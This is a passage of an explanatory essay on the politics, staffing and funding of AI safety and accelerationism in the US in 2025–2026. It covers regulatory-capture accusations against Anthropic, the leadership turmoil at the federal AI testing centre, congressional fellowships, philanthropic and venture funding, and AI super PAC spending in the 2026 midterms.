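David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when a company shapes the rules in its own favour. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Andreessen had made the same accusation of regulatory capture in 2023 against unnamed "Bootleggers".

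Clark said the attack puzzled him. Amodei published a longer reply a week later. He said Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He also said the company would prefer a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and noted that SB 53, the California transparency law it had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

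Much of the charge fails because of the exemption. Suppose obeying the law costs $10 million a year. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing, while a company just above it would pay 2% of its revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If it kept up that pace for a year, the same $10 million would be about 0.015% of its revenue. So the law favours the biggest companies over medium-sized ones, but most of Anthropic's serious competitors are at least as rich as it is. Sacks would have a stronger case against a rule that made every developer buy a licence.

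One line in Clark's essay does help Sacks's case: "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". That is roughly what a cynic would expect a company lobbyist to think. But Clark had been worrying about the boat since 2016, when he worked for a nonprofit and had no large AI company to protect. A person can believe a danger is real and also know that fear of it is politically useful. Sacks's accusation holds only if the fear is a pretext, and he offered no evidence that it was.

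Anthropic's later conflict with the government also makes it an unlikely case of regulatory capture, because the company lost favour in Washington. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. An accelerationist could still answer that the dispute made Anthropic more attractive to idealistic engineers.

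By then the attack had spread from Anthropic to effective altruism as a whole. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the administration's attacks on the movement for promoting "doom" and reported that critics called those attacks a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI. In the angriest version, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Palantir executive Shyam Sankar argued that the movement's ideas and money run through both the institutions that build AI and those that hope to govern it. He compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to direct everyone else.

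Anthropic does have ties to effective altruism. A forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, pointed out that Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge and that he once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. When the post was written, Anthropic's trustees included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It is much harder to show that these people want to keep AI from the public, since Anthropic plainly wants more customers and already has nearly 2,000 who each pay it at least $1 million a year.

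Accelerationists who care only about speed have reasons both to criticise and to welcome Anthropic. Its lobbying may slow AI down a little, but its engineers have built some of the strongest models in the world, and warnings about AI's dangers helped to recruit some of those engineers.

### "A talent programme for Anthropic"

Safety advocates who want AI development to stop complain about the same recruits for the opposite reason. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the magazine AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). The essay argued that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take over the lead.

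Some effective altruists agree. They say technical safety training could lead to many useful jobs, but in practice it leads to the AI companies, which offer the most pay and prestige. They also think ambitious newcomers learn not to criticise Anthropic. Others in the movement reply that effective altruists are a minority on many company safety teams and do most of the scrappy, badly paid work elsewhere. Both sides rely mostly on personal experience.

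The movement can't be supplying much of the industry's workforce. Even if all 631 alumni of the MATS fellowship had joined the ten companies Zeki tracked, they would make up only about 3% of the technical staff there. Some of the movement's recruits would not have joined a company anyway. The technology journalist Afra said in 硅谷101's *AI安全背后的哲学思想* (2026) that established think tanks in Washington struggle to hire AI policy analysts because capable young people go to groups funded by effective altruists.

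Williams's complaint is mainly about the movement's ties to Anthropic, which a head count does not measure. The movement supplied several of the company's founders and early staff, and the first few dozen people at a company matter far more than the next few thousand. Those people now have colleagues, friends and sometimes fortunes tied to Anthropic. With these ties, the movement will find it hard to campaign for a law that would shut the company down, even if nobody in it is dishonest.

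Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety is more worried about what some of these employees believe. His essay "Suicidal Compassion", also in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever or whatever enjoys it.

The arithmetic behind this fear is simple. Suppose a utilitarian thinks a universe of happy AIs would be worth *V* times as much as a future in which humans stay in charge, and that a failed attempt would leave nothing of value. The gamble looks worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below

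1 − 1/*V*

If *V* is 10, the utilitarian would accept a 90% risk of extinction. If *V* is 1,000, the limit is 99.9%.

However, this treats the choice as now or never. If people could reach the same happy universe later and more safely, a utilitarian should wait, for the reason Bostrom gave in "Astronomical Waste". The danger comes from a utilitarian who believes cautious humans would never allow such a universe. Some people in the industry see no reason to prefer human values to those of machines, but the clearest examples are accelerationists such as Verdon and Mechanize's Matthew Barnett, not Anthropic's safety staff.

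Hendrycks's argument also sits badly with his claim after OpenAI's board crisis that competition, not ideology, would shape AI. If that is right, a few utilitarians on the staff will change little. If he has since changed his mind and employees' beliefs do matter, then it also matters whether careful people take these jobs, which is Anthropic's own argument for hiring on its mission. (Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.)

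Anthropic's defenders usually reply that alignment is easier than these critics think, so a careful company in the lead has a good chance of getting it right. Better hiring won't settle that disagreement, because it is about the technology. The complaint about money is more practical, and Carlsmith has addressed it. He accepted Anthropic shares when he joined, and wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see the shares lose their value. He admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

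One reader asked why he had taken the shares at all, arguing that someone whose work includes judging Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that the model is unsafe. The reader was right, and the problem has grown with the share price. Anthropic could pay people in such jobs entirely in cash. Candidates would then have to be willing to give up the shares, which would be much better evidence of commitment to the mission than anything they wrote on an application form.

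## Government posts: the fight over who runs federal AI testing

Someone can also lose a job for having worked at Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, to run the federal office that tests advanced AI models, but he was out of the job after four days.

The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after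 Trump ordered agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

### Why a small office matters

CAISI's staff test whether new models can help people hack computers or build biological and nuclear weapons (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Companies have taken part voluntarily. When CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in the US government matched its technical skill (Fortune, 2025).

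ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of the center, CAISI, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Ryan Kidd guessed that a frontier AI company pays a junior engineer about $350,000. At that salary, CAISI's entire budget would cover 28 junior engineers and leave nothing for computers. CAISI therefore has to attract people who will accept less money because they care about the work, and many of the people who care most about testing AI for catastrophic risks come from the AI safety movement.

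Federal test results can affect whether a company may sell its product. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models because it was worried about their hacking abilities. It lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

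Accelerationists have good reason to care who does this work. In the earlier example, losing one engineer delayed an AI project by about nine hours. A tester who holds up a release for a week delays it about 19 times as long, though this affects only one company's model. Safety advocates worry that an unskilled tester may miss a dangerous ability and give everybody false confidence.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

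Christiano's research record made him an obvious choice to lead the institute's safety work. In March 2024, before any Commerce Department announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. One source also said officials had rushed his hiring without anyone knowing.

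The evidence for a revolt was thin. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", but did not say that they worked at NIST or name anyone who had threatened to leave. A month later, the article behind Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* still described the staff's opposition as a rumour. By then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had appointed Christiano and four others, whom she called "the best in their fields". The Slashdot headline also overstated Christiano's authority, since Kelly ran the institute and he was one of seven people in its leadership.

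Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment. Biden's executive order on AI required the institute to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Kaushik considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that. The order also set tight deadlines, so he thought people should celebrate a quick hire. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be uneasy. They were used to carefully measuring things that exist, and the institute was asking them to measure hypothetical risks. He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

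Christiano's qualifications are not enough to answer that unease. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might unintentionally design tests that make one look likely, and a sceptic could just as easily make the opposite mistake. Scientists usually guard against this by publishing their methods and results so that people with other opinions can check them, which works whatever the tester believes.

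Members of both parties on the House Science Committee made a stronger complaint in December 2023, when they criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for research grants related to the institute. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism. If people who know one another through a movement give each other grants without a competition, outsiders can't tell whether the best applicant won. Holding a competition would fix this without anyone having to ask about the applicants' philosophy.

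### Four days in April 2026

Before joining Anthropic, Burns worked at OpenAI, where he was first author of the Superalignment team's paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Few people had more relevant experience, and almost all of them had also worked for a company whose models CAISI tests.

By 23 April, four days after he started by most accounts, Burns had left and the department had named Chris Fall to replace him. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post story based on anonymous sources, the administration asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models.

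The Commerce Department described the change in more routine terms. Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Fall, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts differ over whether Burns ever held the job, but this may be a matter of wording, since he was only on his fourth day and may still have been completing paperwork. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed this. The department gave no reason for his leaving, so it didn't contradict the Post on that more important question. The official who thanked Burns was also anonymous. The only statement that Mitchell attributes to a spokesman praises Fall and doesn't mention Burns.

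The Post's version is more likely to be right, because a department rarely changes its mind about a director in his first week without a specific cause. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also says that the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic, though it may be repeating the Post. But the people who hired Burns almost certainly knew about those ties, because his LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer. Probably the Commerce Department didn't mind them, but the White House objected when it found out later.

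Later reporting fits this explanation. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that a White House official had complained of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department over CAISI. It also reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around when Burns lost the job.

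### Was his old employer a good reason?

A government has good reason to worry about a director who comes straight from a company the office tests. He may own its shares, want to return there, or find it hard to tell old friends that their model is dangerous. Objecting to a director's recent employer is easier to defend than objecting to his beliefs, as Christiano's critics did, because anyone can check where a person worked and what they own.

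Federal ethics rules already cover this case. They generally bar officials from decisions that affect their own investments and from specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency permits it. If CAISI tested models from five companies equally and a director stayed for four years, barring him from one company's tests for the first year would keep him out of 5% of the work.

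The problem would have been bigger in practice, because Anthropic makes some of the strongest models. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's exports that June, Burns would have had to leave the centre's most important case to a deputy. That is a fair reason to have chosen somebody else, but a poor reason to remove him after four days, since the department could have worked this out before it hired him.

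The objection also seems to have been specifically to Anthropic. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, but no account of his removal mentions that as a problem. A rule against recent employees of any AI company would protect the tests from favouritism. Excluding people only from the company that is fighting the government discourages researchers from working for companies that oppose it, and gives companies a reason to keep quiet if they want their former staff to have careers in Washington.

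### Chris Fall, and nobody since

Fall was a much safer appointment politically, with no known ties to effective altruism or to any frontier AI company. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts in naval research, and spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a technical research nonprofit. He knew how to run government science, but nothing in his career had involved testing language models.

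He took over as the centre was losing much of its independence. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Later reports said that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results.

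Some of the objections came from Republicans. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina called the centre's experts a trusted resource for America's top AI companies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let them work alongside the NSA and to publish their research where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. A day earlier, the House Science Committee had advanced a bill by another Republican, Jay Obernolte, to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

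Neither politician was asking for slower AI. Budd argued that testing helps American companies compete, and OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. People who want AI sooner can also want competent testers, because customers will buy a model more readily if they trust the tests. Some people who would never join the safety movement therefore value the centre's expertise.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as the "next Director" who would provide the leadership America needed, and it did not mention a short stay in the statements that reporters quoted. The official's account may be true, but people also say such things to make an unexpected resignation look planned. Neither Fall nor the department has given a fuller explanation.

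Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. According to NIST (2026), he had only just been confirmed as head of the whole agency, so he has to divide his time between the two jobs. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, there was still no permanent director.

By then the White House was taking more direct control. Reuters reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which is possible,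 given how little it has.

The halt to publication matters more than the move. When CAISI published its results, sceptics and safety advocates could check them for signs that the staff were exaggerating a danger or playing one down. Now both have to rely on their opinion of the testers. Even the favourable opinion of Anthropic's safeguards reached the public through Anthropic.

### The fellows in Congress

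A similar argument had begun in 2023 over more junior jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that was then about a year old, trains people who understand AI or biotechnology and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people doing government work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was Horizon's first funder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

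In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI companies, had another, who had come directly from OpenAI.

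Critics disagreed about whom the fellows were helping. Some of Politico's sources thought the fellows would help the industry, because talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from rules that would restrain the companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described them as the AI industry's own staffers writing the industry's rules. Accelerationists think the same network wants to strangle the industry. One fellow might conceivably help some companies and hurt others, by supporting a licence that OpenAI could afford but a start-up couldn't, but showing this would require evidence about actual bills.

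The best evidence of influence concerns limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two Horizon profiles of fellows who had worked on these export controls, one of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both fellows later received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

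This is suggestive, but many Republicans who worry about China wanted export controls independently of effective altruists. A fellow working on a policy the host already supports may change its wording but not its direction. The paper also counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which would be unusual for an operation serving one party. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has recruited fellows too.

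Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their ideology and lets their hosts direct their work. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of opinions, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the fellows are an organised faction, but weaker answers to the worry about their influence. A fellowship can end up with many like-minded people without screening for beliefs, because the people most worried about AI have the most reason to apply. The fellow also decides which facts a senator hears first when nobody else in the office understands the subject.

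Horizon is still recruiting. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), it has more than 100 fellows and alumni. Congress could reduce its dependence on them by paying for its own technical staff. Until it does, removing the fellows would leave many offices with lobbyists as their main source of technical advice. Five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

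The accusation now also covers the start of the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the new staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The documents are good evidence that these people were connected, but weaker evidence that they were doing Anthropic a favour. Anthropic had no product on sale while Matheny was at the White House, and people in the same movement often want the same policies whether or not one of them stands to profit.

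### A faction or a loyalty test?

The worry about a faction is strongest when a group chooses its own members, pays them and works out of sight. Parts of that description fit this history. The safety movement recruits through friends, one funder paid for many of the fellows, and NIST planned grants without announcing a competition. People who disagree with effective altruists are entitled to know these facts.

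Critics who object to testers with ties to AI companies or effective altruism seldom say who should do the testing instead. Stephen McAleese counted about 600 technical AI safety researchers in 2025, and many of them have worked at an AI company, taken a grant from an effective altruist funder, or both. Suppose 100 people could run CAISI's tests well and would accept a government salary. If half have recently worked for a frontier company, half have ties to effective altruism, and the two are unrelated, banning both groups leaves 25. The real shortage is probably worse, because doing the job well usually requires experience with the strongest models.

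The ban would be justified if a biased tester did more harm than an empty post. That could be true of a post with the power to forbid a model. CAISI's staff can only report what they find, and others decide how to act on it, so a biased report does limited damage as long as somebody can check it. The least burdensome safeguards are to make officials disclose who has paid them, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year, and publish the test results. The administration has dropped publication, which was the most useful of the three.

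### The investors

People from the investment industry also took government posts, with far more authority than a head of testing has. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as key architects of Trump's AI policy. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and Krishnan came from Andreessen's firm. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the same firm as Krishnan, now directs the government's personnel office. In October 2026 Trump made Kupor one of four leaders of his Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

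Critics raised the same objection to Sacks. The New York Times reported in 2025 that he had kept investments in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the president. Sacks rejected the charge, and the White House had already given him ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on a subject despite a financial interest in it. He stayed in the job until 2026, when he moved to the president's council of science advisers.

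Krishnan's appointment in 2024 also caused a row, but over his support for skilled immigration (Brady, 2026, *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*). His opponents on the right evidently minded that more than his years at a firm that invests in AI start-ups. He announced his departure in June 2026.

The administration therefore treated two similar conflicts of interest very differently. It allowed an investor to advise on AI policy but removed a researcher whose conflict the ordinary rules could have handled. The best defence of this is that a president may choose advisers who share his views, while a testing office has to be neutral. That is a good principle, but it is equally a reason not to move the testers into the White House.

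Investors' opinions can also match their interests as closely as any former employee's. In July 2026 officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese AI models, which cost much less than American ones. Sacks wrote that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. He may well be right, but start-ups of the kind his firm backs save money by using those models. If Burns had argued for the restrictions while at CAISI, few accelerationists would have ignored his former employer.

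## Who pays: philanthropy, venture capital and political money

Venture investors like Sacks pay people to build AI companies, while philanthropists pay people to work on AI's dangers. Since 2025, rich donors on both sides have also spent heavily on American elections. This money makes some careers possible and others expensive to pursue. Each camp accuses the other of saying what its donors want to hear.

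### The safety movement's largest funder

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mostly training and recruiting newcomers) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of these grants expected the 2026 total to pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

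If $1 billion were divided among the 1,100 or so people Stephen McAleese counted in 2025, each would get about $900,000. Nobody is getting that much, because the grants also pay for computing, some cover two or three years, and the field has probably grown. But lack of money is no longer the main limit on the field's size. Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that staff time limits its own growth.

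Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and a renewal for Epoch AI, where Mechanize's founders used to work. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, start an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

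Accelerationists who complain of talent diversion could cite some of this as an admission. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger budgets, including for "higher salaries to compete for top talent". It has also started Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations, and thinks many people now at frontier AI companies could do more good by founding one. The complaint applies less to Tsimerman's institute, since most leading mathematicians work at universities.

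The funder still turns down many proposals, including good ones, and some of its calls exclude building AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. It covers research and policy but not developing new AI tools for particular health problems. An accelerationist would probably start with the tools, and has a point, because companies tend to neglect patients in poor countries.

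Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, although Coefficient Giving's staff say they recommend such work to other donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, those donors gave more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025, over twice as much as the year before.

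Among the smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, enough for one person to try safety research for a few months. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some of the money for preventing an AI catastrophe comes from a fortune that grows when AI companies do well.

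### Anthropic's founders and staff as donors

Coefficient Giving is also preparing for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding". It doesn't say where this would come from, but Anthropic's shareholders are the obvious candidates. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Someone who owned 1% of a company worth $2 trillion and gave away 80% of that stake would donate $16 billion, enough to cover Coefficient Giving's 2026 AI safety budget 16 times over.

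These donors may not fulfill their pledges, and those who do may prefer to fund malaria nets rather than alignment research. But the prospect of a gift can change how a charity behaves before any money arrives. A charity that hopes to receive Anthropic shares has a reason to criticize Anthropic less, which makes the complaint that EA is too close to the company harder to dismiss. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares early and giving the cash to a fund they don't control.

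More is known about the staff's political gifts, because federal law requires super PACs to name their donors. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. News outlets disagree about how many of his employees gave to the same cause. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage, found counts of four and five donors and totals of $1.26 million and $2.2 million.

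Not all political donations from Anthropic's staff go to safety candidates. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, traces a $250,000 donation from Brown to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Brown's earlier donations had not gone to Republicans, and Shultz connects the change to Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Brown may simply have changed his politics.

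### Money for people who want to build

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and hoping that one or two will grow enough to cover the losses, so they can afford to back people with no track record. Y Combinator, the start-up programme run by the e/acc supporter Garry Tan, has offered $500,000 to each company it accepts, of which $125,000 buys a 7% share.

Some investors also give money away. Peter Thiel's fellowship offers young people $200,000 to leave or skip university and build something, and takes no stake in what they build. Andreessen's firm began making grants to open-source AI developers in 2023 and later started its fellowship for people who make media. These programmes cost little compared with an investment fund, and they help the investors meet founders early.

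Venture capital can make a founder wealthy in a way that a grant can't. Investors in Mechanize paid $9.1 million for less than 2% of the company, so a founder who still owned 10% would have had about $50 million on paper. Someone who starts a safety nonprofit with Coefficient Giving's help may get a good salary and a larger budget than Mechanize had, but won't own shares in the nonprofit.

The investors want a return, though, which limits what founders can do with the money. Some safety work attracts venture capital because a start-up can sell tests or security software to AI companies. A proof that nobody should build the next model is harder to sell, so people who want to do that kind of work need a donor.

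### What a researcher gives up

Pay at safety nonprofits varies widely. MATS fellows who stay on after the first 12 weeks get about $92,000 a year, while METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, advertised technical jobs in 2025 at roughly $250,000 to $430,000. Anthropic has advertised alignment research jobs at salaries starting above $300,000, plus shares, and its salaries for capabilities researchers overlap with these.

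The table shows one researcher's pre-tax pay over five years. The company salary of $350,000 is Ryan Kidd's guess. The $200,000 a year in company shares, valued at the price when the researcher joins, is an assumption, as are the two nonprofit salaries, one for a modest employer and one for a generous one.

| Job | Salary over five years | Total if the share price doesn't change | Total if the shares triple |
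|---|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofit paying $150,000 | $0.75 million | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Safety nonprofit paying $300,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Company safety team | $1.75 million | $2.75 million | $4.75 million |
| Company capabilities post | $1.75 million | $2.75 million | $4.75 million |

Choosing the modest nonprofit over either company job costs $2 million if the share price doesn't change and $4 million if it triples. Choosing the generous nonprofit costs $1.25 million or $3.25 million, respectively. If Kidd's figure already includes shares, the gap is much smaller, and the generous nonprofit pays almost as well as a company whose share price doesn't change.

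The last two rows are the same because the companies pay their safety staff about the same as their other staff. A researcher gives up a lot of pay by working outside the companies, but hardly any by working on safety inside one. This helps explain why so many people trained by the safety movement end up working at the companies, whatever they think about accelerating AI.

The exception is the highest-paid researchers. Meta made its enormous offers in 2025 to people who could improve its models. A researcher offered $10 million a year would give up $48.5 million over five years by joining even a generous nonprofit paying $300,000 a year. Safety groups can't match Meta's offers, and donors who tried would have little money left for anyone else.

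A researcher could also take the company job and donate the difference in pay, which effective altruists call earning to give. The $2 million would cover two or three modest nonprofit salaries for the same five years, or fewer after tax. This option was attractive when the field was short of money, but it is much less so if Coefficient Giving is right that projects are now short of people, because the donation would mostly go toward unfilled positions.

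When safety work paid badly, applicants had to care about it, but a nonprofit job that pays $300,000 will attract some who don't. Andreessen's gibe about people who earn a living from alarm may come to describe a few of them. But anyone who wanted only money and could get a job at an AI company would still take that instead.

### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the political network that OpenAI employees complained about, wants a single set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. It runs one super PAC for Democratic voters, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. The lead committee reported to the Federal Election Commission that it received $50.3 million and spent $11 million between mid-August and the end of 2025.

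By the end of March 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and it has raised almost nothing since. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a running tally of the filings, puts the super PAC's whole network at $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent, in 50 races. Four people gave $75 million of the money raised. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

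The network claims to have raised far more. It told NOTUS that it took in $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by April its figure was over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). These totals include money raised by affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors. They may also include money that was promised but not yet given. In the autumn Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

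Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger AI rules and has the same structure. Anthropic gave the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July (Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026)). The nonprofit gave $24.3 million to three super PACs, according to filings examined by Koltai (2026) in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Democratic organisers backed by technology workers founded a much smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, which had about $400,000 in July (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

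The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a former Palantir engineer who had written an AI safety bill as a New York state assemblyman. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and groups on the safety side spent $19 million for him, Fortune (2026) reported. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who told both AI companies he wouldn't take his cues from either.

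Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it was outspent by more than two to one, so its money probably doesn't explain the outcome. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Other technical people considering politics may instead conclude that an engineer who writes an AI law now has to expect millions of dollars of hostile advertising and can't be sure that a friendly network will counter it.

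Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, as voters turned against data centres. Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. Most of the other Republicans that AI super PACs supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

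Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", because Democrats won control of Congress that night and plenty of Republicans the industry hadn't backed also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in some races, but voters can object to a data centre without having any opinion about the risk of extinction from AI.

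The safety side raised much less but may have spent as much. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170 million by the cryptocurrency groups. That leaves about $80 million for all AI groups, and Leading the Future's network spent less than half of it.

### How much of the money is hidden

Accelerationists say that undisclosed money sustains the safety movement. Andreessen called it "dark money", and Sacks spoke of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". For research and training, the charge of secrecy is mostly wrong. Coefficient Giving publishes its totals and many of its grants, and its main donors are well known. In its announcement for 2026, it put a single year's spending above Sacks's figure. However, it doesn't publish every grant, and American charities don't have to disclose their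 donors publicly.

The charge is much fairer when applied to political money. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, but the group doesn't have to name its other donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic forbids the group to spend the company's money on elections. If that condition covers all $40 million, the $24.3 million that reached the super PACs came from donors the public can't identify.

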